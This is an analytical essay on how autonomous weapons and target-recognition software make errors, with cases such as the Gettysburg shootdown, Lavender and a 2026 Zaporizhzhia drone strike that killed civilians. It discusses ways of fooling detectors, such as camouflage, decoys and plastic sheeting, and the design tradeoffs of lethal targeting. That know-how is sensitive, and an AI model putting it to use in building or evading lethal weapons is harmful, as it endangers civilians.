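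Better information was available nearby. The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The strike group's lawyer, on the carrier, noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us".

The Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to TWZ. The officer monitoring the battle for the strike group gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. In Shukla's chronology, the cruiser detected the two tracks at 11:23 pm, announced the first engagement a minute later and fired the second missile about 40 seconds after the first. An immediate order might have prevented the second jet's near miss, but there was very little time to save the first. Investigators concluded that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according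 to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

The strike group operated under "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior objects. As in Patriot's automatic mode, a supervisor who is too confused, distracted or slow to object in effect allows the shot. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose identification systems and data links all work, and that the strike group needed tighter control because of the known faults.

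Investigators held that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. But they acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond the captain's control, had constrained the choice, and that the captain's team could not help correct a poor understanding of the situation. These findings are compatible because the strike group as a whole knew enough to protect the jets, but that knowledge did not reach the captain.

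The Associated Press reports that investigators largely blamed poorly trained sailors who relied too much on technology. That sounds like the automation bias of the Patriot crews, who in 2003 believed the computer when it displayed a missile. The Gettysburg's crew, however, seem to have trusted their equipment to recognise friendly aircraft, so when it did not identify an aircraft as friendly, they took that as evidence of an enemy. Training people to question what a computer displays will not necessarily teach them to consider what it may have missed.

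A person can stop a software error if they have another source of information. A radio call to the carrier's approach controllers would have been one, because it would not have depended on IFF or Link 16. Asking another officer to look at the same screen would have added much less. The crew held fire on the third jet, but the published accounts do not explain why, so this is weak evidence that human judgement corrected the error.

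The equipment failures were easy to forecast. If eleven failures a day occur at random times, the chance of at least one in any five hours is about 90%. Anyone reading the logbook could therefore have predicted that the IFF would very likely fail at some point during the night, but not how many friendly aircraft would be nearby at that moment or whether the crew would expect them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted having "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. Even a good assessment could not have predicted which night or which jet would be involved. It could still have justified requiring voice confirmation from the carrier before any shot at an unknown aircraft, although this would have slowed the response to real missiles.

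## Trials of trained target recognition: when the battlefield differs from the training data

GAO found the cause of the Dhahran failure by reading the Patriot computer's instructions, and the British inquiry could call the 2003 missile criteria too broad because they were written down. Software that learns to recognise targets from examples has no such written criteria. It typically errs when the battlefield differs from those examples, and an army may not discover these errors until it uses the weapon there.

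Cummings (2026) writes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows rules written by programmers. Developers are working to add software that learns, but armies seldom disclose its problems, so most of the public evidence about it comes from trials and published experiments.

### A fault with no line of code

Most trained recognition software is a neural network, a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network to recognise tanks, developers feed it labelled images, and a computer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference between the network's output and the labels. After many repetitions, the network can score each object in a new image, and the score can be compared with the weapon's threshold.

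The code that does this arithmetic may be short and correct even if the network mistakes tractors for tanks, so inspecting every line may not reveal the cause. The mistake comes from the combined effect of many weights, none of which represents "tractor" on its own, and the fault is usually in the training data.

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call such systems black boxes because their operators cannot tell why they reached a particular decision. That is a little too strong, since engineers can alter an image and watch how the score changes, but these tests show only the effects of the changes engineers thought to try.

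Developers commonly split their images at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. Because both parts come from the same collection, the test measures only how well the network handles more images of the same kind. If all the images were taken in summer, the test cannot measure how well the network recognizes targets in snow.

### What can be wrong with the examples

The best-known failure of this kind came from unrepresentative data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles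 from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, but estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

Simpson blamed the training data. He did not say how many images the test used, or how many errors were missed missiles (type II) and how many were other objects the program took for missiles (type I). The 25% figure came from a test, though Military Times later described it as accuracy "in real conditions".

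Armies struggle to fill such gaps in their training data because they cannot photograph an enemy's missiles from every angle, as a car company can with pedestrians. Defense One adds that an army may have plenty of overhead images but very few of any other type.

Wrong labels can do more harm than missing data. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained software to find vehicles in infrared images from drones. To get more training data, they had image generators turn colour photographs into infrared ones, and they reused the original labels. One generator sometimes moved the vehicles, so the labels no longer marked the right places. On images from a new setting, the detector trained with this extra material scored 46.3, compared with 50.8 for one trained without it. (The score is mean average precision,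 or mAP. It runs from 0 to 100 and falls if a detector misses objects, raises false alarms or marks their positions inexactly.)

A network may also learn to rely on incidental features. If every training photograph of a tank has snow in it, the network may treat snow as a sign of a tank, and testing it on photographs from the same day will not reveal this. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, call such features visual shortcuts. They trained a detector on 360 images of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. It scored 86.6 on 190 new images of uncamouflaged vehicles but 56.8 on 303 images of vehicles under foliage, netting or other camouflage.

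These were close-up photographs taken at ground level, and the vehicles were generally clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar tanks apart, such as the German Leopard 2, the American M1A2 and the Russian T-90. A weapon that confused them could make both kinds of error, sparing an enemy tank and attacking a friendly one. When the researchers covered parts of the training images with plain black bars, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 62.6. This probably helped because the detector had been relying on features that camouflage hides.

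In a sales presentation in October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company showed a video of an algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. Popular Science reports that the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. If the software was meant to detect people, the tree was a false alarm, and if it was meant to detect vehicles, both were. In a weapon, these false alarms would be type I errors. One video cannot show how often they happened, and Popular Science does not explain the cause.

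### Darkness, glare and unfamiliar ground

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) later measured such errors more systematically in *AegisBench*, testing three detectors designed to find missing people in drone images. One of their two sets of test images showed 1,097 people, mostly actors playing the injured or lost. They used software to add rain, smoke, dust and other effects to the images. They set each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, because a search team could not adjust it for every change in the weather. The table gives the share of people each detector found when the effects were strongest.

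| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Rain | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| Glare on water | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| Smoke | 30% | 32% | 39% |
| Dust | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low-light images had about one twenty-second of the original light, which the researchers compare to a dim dusk. Lowering the threshold would hardly have helped, because a performance measure covering all thresholds also fell almost to zero. On 300 real photographs taken at dusk or night, YOLOv11 found two of 759 people. The urban setting may explain some of the misses, since the detector was trained on a different kind of scene.

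Darkness caused missed detections, but glare caused both missed detections and false alarms. In clear images, Faster R-CNN found about 964 people and raised 33 false alarms. With glare, it found about 690 people and raised 655 false alarms, so almost half of its detections were wrong. Poor viewing conditions can increase both kinds of error because they leave the software with less information, whereas changing the threshold reduces one kind and increases the other.

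Detectors can be expected to do worse in dim light, but it is much harder to predict which one will decline most. On the other set of images, which showed wilderness from high altitude, RT-DETR was the best of the three in clear light. When the researchers cut the light to a third, RT-DETR found none of the people, while Faster R-CNN found 45% of them. The effects of smoke and dust were also hard to predict. At their strongest, they reduced the contrast of the images almost equally, but YOLOv11 found 39% of people through smoke and 6% through dust.

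However, the worst failure was repeatable once it had been measured. The researchers trained YOLOv11 twice more from different random starting points, and it again found nobody in the darkest images. Most of the bad weather in the study is simulated, which is its main weakness. The researchers list a high school as their affiliation, and they have published their code and results so others can check them.

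Eker and colleagues tested an infrared detector on familiar and unfamiliar collections of images. It scored 63.3 on new images from the collections it was trained on, 50.8 on a new collection filmed from a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on one filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Most of the training images came from 80 metres or higher. Some collections are harder than others, so the drop alone does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity. But adding real infrared images from each new setting to the training data raised the last two scores to 67.5 and 52.3, so missing examples accounted for about 27 points of the shortfall on the low-altitude images.

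Detectors trained only on civilian images also do badly on military ones. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The best scored about 29 out of 100. Under a stricter scoring rule, none exceeded 10 on small objects seen from the air. These scores somewhat overstate the practical problem, because a detector could lose marks if it found a tank but drew a box that left out the gun barrel. The researchers still concluded that training on military images is crucial.

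The detector in a weapon that shoots down drones can have the same trouble. In *SimD3* (2026), the better of two detectors found 73% of the drones in images from a familiar collection, and 90% of its detections were correct. On an unfamiliar collection, it found 37% of the drones, and 42% of its detections were correct.

Engineers can often predict whether a detector will miss more targets or raise more false alarms. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) surveys research that found fog mainly increases missed detections. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) notes that software may confuse vehicles with rubbish bins or air-conditioning units in cluttered scenes. An army that knows a detector's weaknesses could keep the weapon on the ground in fog or at dusk.

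Arthur Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" in the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announcement of a report on data problems in these systems. The experiments support only part of this claim. Poor light, new terrain and camouflage are foreseeable causes of failure, and tests can measure the effect of each. Combinations are harder to predict, because nobody can test every mixture of smoke, dusk, viewing angle and vehicle type.

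According to Cummings, developers of self-driving cars anticipated missed detections but recognised the problem of false detections only after the cars were on the road. Cummings analysed crashes of self-driving cars in San Francisco and attributed 50% of them to possible false detections, in which a car braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist and another vehicle hit it from behind. Missed detections accounted for 10%. The 50% figure is probably too high, since about 30% of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions. It is also a share of crashes, so it does not measure how often the software detects something that is not there.

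Missed detections are harder to notice than false ones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an operator who sees no detections cannot tell an empty landscape from a detector that has stopped working. In war, a false engagement may leave a wrecked car and witnesses, but if a drone flies past a tank without recognising it, there may be nothing to investigate. Battlefield reports will therefore tend to undercount type II errors.

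### What 90% confidence is worth

If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 detections that it reports with 90% confidence will be real targets. Suppose that a commander receives 100 such detections of missile launchers, but the system is right only 25% of the time. (The figures come from Simpson's test, although Simpson's 25% may also have counted missed missiles.)

| | What the commander expects | What the commander gets |
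|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 25 |
| Other objects | 10 | 75 |
| Likely range for the number of launchers | 84 to 96 | 17 to 33 |

The ranges would cover about 95% of such batches if the errors were independent. If the errors shared a cause, such as a new sensor angle, a batch's results could be much better or much worse.

Suppose also that sparing a launcher does one unit of harm and attacking a wrong object does four. The weapon should then attack only when its confidence is above 80%. It reports 90% for every object, so it attacks them all. The commander expects 10 wrong attacks, which would do 40 units of harm, compared with 90 units for sparing 90 launchers. In fact, 75 of the attacks are wrong and do 300 units of harm, while holding fire would have spared 25 launchers and done 25 units.

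Soldiers could expose the problem by inspecting just ten of the detected objects. A system that was right 90% of the time would get at least seven right in about 99% of such checks, while a system that was right 25% of the time would do so in fewer than 1%. But soldiers often cannot inspect objects in enemy territory before an attack, and may not be able to afterwards.

High confidence in an unfamiliar setting is not surprising. A typical classifier divides its confidence among the categories it has learned, so it can give a high score to an object that resembles none of its examples. A change in the base rate can also spoil calibration, even if the software separates launchers from other objects as well as ever. If the objects of each type still look the same, then

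true odds = stated odds × (base-rate odds in the field / base-rate odds in training)

Suppose that half of the objects in the training data were launchers, so the odds that any given object was a launcher were 1 to 1. A stated confidence of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1. If only one object in 28 is a launcher in the field, the starting odds there are 1 to 27, and multiplying the two gives true odds of 9 to 27, or a probability of 25%. An army that knew the base rate in the field could correct the stated confidence this way, but the same correction would not work for an unfamiliar sensor angle, because the objects themselves would look different.

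### Opponents who look for the gaps

Unlike weather, an enemy will deliberately look for a detector's weaknesses. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that Scharre recounts in a 2023 book. A squad of US marines spent six days walking around in front of a system that was being trained to identify people. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach and touch it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

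All eight were missed detections, or type II errors. The system had learned from people walking, and the marines moved in other ways. The trial does not give a general error rate, because the marines deliberately chose behaviour that the training had not covered. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the trial did not reflect what such systems could do by 2023.

Deception can also cause type I errors. An enemy may use decoys to draw fire, or alter an object so that software misclassifies it. Popular Science mentions an experiment in which software identified an apple as an iPod after researchers put a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

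An opponent who adapts makes even average error rates harder to forecast. A detector that finds 95% of tanks this month will probably find about 95% next month if the tanks, the terrain and the weather stay the same. But if the enemy discovers an effective disguise, the detection rate could fall close to zero, and it would fall for every weapon running the same software.

### Systems that keep learning

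Most trained systems are static, meaning their weights do not change after training. They can still perform worse as the world changes. Colijn and Podar give the examples of a long war altering the environment and soldiers changing uniforms.

Some systems keep adjusting their weights on new data after deployment. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification means less for such a weapon, since its behaviour may no longer match what the testers saw. An enemy could also feed it misleading data. The article describes recent attacks by drones that reportedly chose targets without a human operator, but says the AI in them was not adapting to battlefield data.

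Experiments suggest that retraining a detector for one condition can make it worse in others. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors with darkened images, and the share of people found in the darkest pictures rose from zero to between 6% and 19%. In the real night photographs, YOLOv11 found four of the 759 people instead of two. Across 24 other conditions, the retraining made Faster R-CNN slightly better on average, but it lowered RT-DETR's detection rate by more than three percentage points in 17 of them. Liezenga and colleagues retrained a version of RT-DETR on civilian drone images. Its score on images from the air rose from 18.7 to 25.8, but its score on images from the ground fell from 29.7 to 21.9.

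The researchers found these side effects because they repeated the whole set of tests afterwards. A weapon that learned during a campaign could change in similar ways without anyone testing it again. Weapons that learned separately would also become less alike, which would make them less likely to fail together, but a test of one would reveal less about the others.

### Lavender's reported 10% error rate

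Lavender, an Israeli military system, lists people as possible targets for humans to approve. It does not attack anyone by itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but its reported error rate is relevant because it comes from a war rather than a trial.

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) describes an Israeli army system of that name, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the system. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

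The 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. If that share held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That is about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so a very low false-alarm rate can still put thousands of people in danger. The sources gave no figure for militants whom Lavender missed.

A sample of 300 would put the true error rate between about 7% and 13%, but only at the threshold used for that sample. The army's later choices could have changed that rate by much more. One officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers.

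The labels were also doubtful. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Including them would have made the system more likely to mark civilians who communicated in similar ways. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, the 10% figure is too low. It also leaves out anyone killed beside the person marked. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

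The officers knew that Lavender might mistakenly mark an operative's relative, a person with the same name and nickname, or someone using a phone that an operative had given away. One source said that mistakes "were treated statistically." The human check often took about 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was male, so it could not catch these errors when the person was a man.

In a statement to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. The IDF described the system as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

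Other evidence makes it hard to accept that Lavender is a simple database. A separate report in the NZ Herald describes it as a machine-learning tool that gives a percentage score for militant membership. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. The commander said the army set the threshold and people made the final decisions. The 10% figure is less certain because it rests on unnamed officers' accounts of an internal check.

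## Zaporizhzhia, 2026: a drone that chose its own aim point kills three civilians

The officers who described Lavender said that a person approved each target, however hastily. The Russian drone that attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had no radio link, so nobody could approve or stop its final choice, according to a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Operators had launched it towards a petrol station, and software on board chose the exact point to hit, probably a propane tank. The drone struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them.

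The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to 5 kg of explosive, according to Channel 24's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. A pilot normally steers it by radio, but Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that this one flew in with about five others and that none of them were transmitting. It also reports that the petrol station was 14 km from the front line. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

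The first official account, given that evening by the regional administration, was that a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station and damaged cars, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026). The administration counted two dead and nine injured. The two accounts may describe different drones from the same group, or the first may have been imprecise. The later account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and draws on people who examined the wreckage. The difference matters because a drone that reached the station would not have failed in the way the investigation describes.

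### The evidence that nobody was steering

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Most of their findings have more than one explanation.

| Finding | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from the group | A pilot steering by radio | A pilot steering through a cable, or a drone flying to a fixed point |
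| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | A drone that cannot process images | Software that only assists a pilot |
| Stored images of the terrain | Complete dependence on satellite navigation | A drone flying to a fixed point by comparing the ground with the images |
| Code specifying the kinds of object to attack | A drone that can only fly to a fixed point | A drone that found no such object on this flight |

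The computer alone would be weak evidence that the drone had no pilot. Lenta.ru's *В Минобороны Украины описали новую разработку России словами «противник прогрессирует»* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist then advising Ukraine's defence minister, found such a computer in a captured Molniya. It was a target-recognition module, but it was connected between the camera and a radio modem, so that drone could still have had a pilot. On 1 July Beskrestnov reported an attack by a Molniya with no control antenna, according to Channel 24.

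A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable also emits no radio signal. Beskrestnov said Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). But such a drone normally carries a spool of cable, and none of the accounts mentions one.

The code is the strongest evidence, and investigators could read it only because the module was unencrypted. Ukrainian officials said that some of the drones had failed to detonate, which left investigators largely intact ones to examine. Russia had tried to prevent such examination, since the Molniya that Euromaidan Press describes had a separate circuit meant to blow it up when someone opened the top cover. Russia could probably encrypt future modules easily.

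Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins, but the description of the code comes from experts on one side of the war. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators read modules from this attack and from intact test drones, so it is unclear whether the fatal drone's module survived the explosion.

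It is therefore fairly well established that Russia was sending Molniyas to Zaporizhzhia without pilots and with software that picks out certain kinds of object. The fatal drone was very likely one of them. The claim that it recognised a propane tank before it hit the wall is an inference from its training. None of the accounts mentions a log of what the software detected in the last seconds, and a list of target types cannot show which object, if any, it selected.

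Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told the newspaper that this was the first documented attack in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Her claim is narrower than some later reports. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, which would include soldiers. Tom's Hardware reports that Russia has used another drone, the V2U, in combat since February 2025 and has tested its ability to select its own targets. The V2U may have killed people without anyone recovering the evidence. Mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons, have killed civilians for generations.

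### Whether this was a type I error

Three dead civilians look like the result of a false engagement. But nothing published suggests that the software mistook the building, or the people beside it, for a target. At least three sequences of events would fit the evidence:

- The software recognised a propane tank correctly, and the drone hit the building on its way there.
- The software mistook something on or near the building for a propane tank and steered towards it.
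- The software had not yet selected anything, and the drone hit the building while still navigating to the station.

The published accounts favour the first sequence. Tom's Hardware writes that the drone failed to clear the building on its approach, and The Insider that it failed to manoeuvre around it. But if a camera can see a tank, nothing solid stands on the straight line between them. A drone heading for a visible tank could therefore hit a building only if it left that line or if a wing caught a corner that the camera could see past. A fixed-wing aircraft can leave the line because it needs room to turn or because wind pushes it sideways. If none of this happened, the drone probably had no tank in view when it hit the building, so the third sequence deserves more weight than the press accounts give it.

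Someone who knew how autonomous drones fly and navigate could have predicted that they would sometimes hit apartment blocks when flying low over a city, but not which block or who would be sheltering beside it. Beskrestnov estimates that such drones can fly 20 to 40 metres above the ground, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Флеш*, and a nine-storey apartment block is about 27 metres tall. Terrain images can help a drone find its position, but an overhead photograph does not directly show how tall a building is.

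Only the second sequence involves a type I error of recognition. The first involves neither a type I nor a type II error, because the software found its target, although the tank survives as it would after a missed engagement. A trial that scored the software on finding propane tanks would count the first sequence as a success. The effect is like that of a shell that falls short, except that a pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall and steered away. Pilots crash drones too, so a pilot might still have hit the building.

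People had already put civilians in danger by choosing to send the drone to a petrol station, as part of a wider pattern of such attacks. UNN reported in *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026) that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since that morning. Five days earlier they had struck others in south-eastern Ukraine, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* (2026). None of the accounts mentions any military use of the station.

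If the station was purely civilian, the drone followed its target profile correctly when it selected one of the tanks, but the selection was a type I error by the legal test. More accurate recognition would not have helped. Better navigation might have made the attack worse, because a drone that cleared the building and hit a full tank could have killed more people than the one that hit the wall. Recognition error rates measure how well a weapon carries out its instructions, so they are a poor measure of danger to civilians when the instructions are to attack a civilian place.

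### Designating a target and choosing a category

For about two years, both armies had been using software to steer drones into targets. Usually, an operator finds a target and marks it on the screen, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at that object for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. The American directive would class such a weapon as semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the target.

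The word "autonomous" often obscures this difference. *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* describes a system that automates 95% of the process of intercepting a Shahed, a Russian attack drone, from launching the interceptor to destroying the target. But the operator still selects the Shahed and gives the command to strike. Hindustan Times reports that in tests by Ukraine's defence ministry in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry says that a person decides when to use the technology.

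With selection by category, the operator specifies a kind of object and the software looks for an example. Beskrestnov told Novyny.LIVE in October that a Russian drone could be told to find a railway, follow it to a train and attack the locomotive. Another could look for a warehouse, recognising it by its appearance and the lorries parked nearby. He said Molniyas using such technology were making dozens of attacks a day on the Zaporizhzhia front.

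The two methods can differ greatly in their risk of false engagements, even with the same recognition software. If the software mistakes a share f of other objects for targets, and the drone examines n of them, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

assuming that the mistakes are independent. Take an invented false-alarm rate of 0.2%. A drone that must tell a marked lorry from five objects beside it has about a 1% chance of a false match. A drone that searches a district and examines 500 objects has about a 63% chance, unless it finds a real target first. A person who marks the target can choose wrongly as well, but the software then has far fewer opportunities to add errors of its own.

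Accounts differ on how much the Zaporizhzhia drone's software chose. Hindustan Times reports that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Meduza reports that they programmed it to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, where the software picked an object. If the station itself was the target, the software chose only an aim point, and the weapon was arguably semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked a propane tank anywhere along its route, the software was clearly choosing targets. The code's list of object types fits this second possibility better, but the accounts do not explain how far from the station the drone could search.

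Rob Lee, an analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, said in December 2026 that automatic recognition in Russia's weapons often produced many false positives. He said nobody should use it without human involvement, according to OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*. He added that some of the drones were fully autonomous, while others combined remote and automatic control. Lee gave no error rate, and anyone outside Russia would struggle to calculate one, because investigators can record where drones land but seldom know what the software had selected.

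Hindustan Times points out that two drones with the same airframe, camera and computer may work by different methods. An observer on the ground could not tell them apart, and the wreckage may not help if the module is encrypted or burnt.

### Ukraine's own autonomous attacks

Ukrainian officials and manufacturers say Ukraine has used similar weapons. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line in 2024 in an autonomous "Terminator Mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

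Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light* describes the method. A quadcopter flew to the front, circled for roughly ten minutes and then began looking for people to attack. It had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Soldiers later flew a piloted drone over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of" Russian soldiers and one truck.

The story comes mainly from what one manufacturer said at a press event, and Small Wars Journal treats it as unconfirmed. The accounts do not include what happened to the rest of the ten drones. An inspection flight could be used to count bodies and wrecks in the area, but it could easily have missed a drone that had attacked a bush or flown past a soldier without detecting him.

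Kokhanovskyy said of the quadcopter that "everything it sees will be killed". If the target profile is any person in a certain area, the software makes a false engagement by its own standard only if it attacks something that is not a person. It could still attack a medic, a civilian who had stayed behind or a soldier trying to surrender. A broad profile makes a weapon appear more accurate because fewer outcomes count as errors. The users then must know that everyone in the area is a lawful target, which is easier to establish in a trench line than in a town.

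Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the 2024 mission a one-off test and reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. It is unclear how these tests fit the rules. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the tests. As with propane tanks, recognising a fuel depot does not establish that it is a lawful target.

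### Plastic sheeting around the tanks

Zaporizhzhia's defenders have put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting, Tom's Hardware reports. The netting can physically stop a drone, whatever software it runs. They have also propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks. The sheeting is meant to cause a type II error in image recognition by making the tanks look unlike those in the training images. Nothing published suggests that the sheeting caused the miss on 6 July.

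A drone that fails to recognise a tank is still flying over a city with its explosive, and its program determines what it does next. It might crash when its battery runs out, dive at a fixed point, or keep searching and attack a water tank or parked lorry that scores just above the threshold. In that last case, a missed engagement at the petrol station would lead to a false engagement a few streets away.

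Attacks on Kyiv show that this worry is realistic, although the cause there was jamming, not camouflage. Beskrestnov said in December 2026 that some Russian drones that could not identify their target because of jamming kept searching for as long as they had fuel, according to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*. Others ran a different program and could strike without identifying a target precisely. Stanovych's *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's warning that such drones now strike wherever they are.

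Russian officials have blamed Ukrainian jamming for drones that fell on civilians. Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine* reports that Beskrestnov rejected this explanation, saying that jamming cannot disable the altimeter that controls the drone's height. The two statements are compatible, because jamming may keep a drone from reaching its intended target, but whoever programmed the drone decided what it would do afterwards. UNN's *New technologies in Russian drones* reports that Beskrestnov also said specialists would have to investigate each crash separately.

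Hiding the tanks can still be worthwhile. Let T be the average harm when a drone hits a tank, E the average harm when it fails to find one, and q the chance that the sheeting hides the tank. Then

average harm = (1 − q)T + qE

Suppose that a hit on a tank kills four people on average, that a drone which finds no tank kills one, and that the sheeting works half the time. The sheeting then reduces average deaths per drone from 4 to 2.5. But an average of 0.5 of those deaths are among people elsewhere, who would have been safe if the drone had found the tank. If the station were closed and empty and the streets around it were crowded, a drone that found no tank could kill more people on average than one that hit a tank, and the sheeting would do more harm than good.

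The benefit may not last, because Russian developers can change the training data. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, covering parts of the training images with black bars improved a detector's score on camouflaged vehicles. Training on images of tanks behind plastic might have a similar effect. Beskrestnov told Novyny.LIVE that Russian channels were offering money for videos of Shahed strikes. He thought the purpose was to analyse how well the drones' visual navigation worked.

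## Rules that demand predictable weapons, and what testing can prove

The US military must test an autonomous weapon before it uses one, and the Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough. Both rules depend on being able to establish in advance how a weapon will behave. Testing can do this for a program that stays the same and runs in familiar conditions, though it takes far more trials than most people would guess. It proves much less about how the weapon will behave after its program has changed, or when an enemy is looking for its weaknesses.

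### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. FAS reported at the time that it was meant to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.

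The policy gives no number for "sufficient confidence". It assigns a senior official to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not set those thresholds.

Most new autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and a second approval before they enter service. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised ones that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode appears to fit the exemption, even though the Patriot is one of the few types of autonomous weapon known to have killed friendly airmen. The battery would still need testing.

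Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping ambiguous terms and for allowing officials to waive some senior reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

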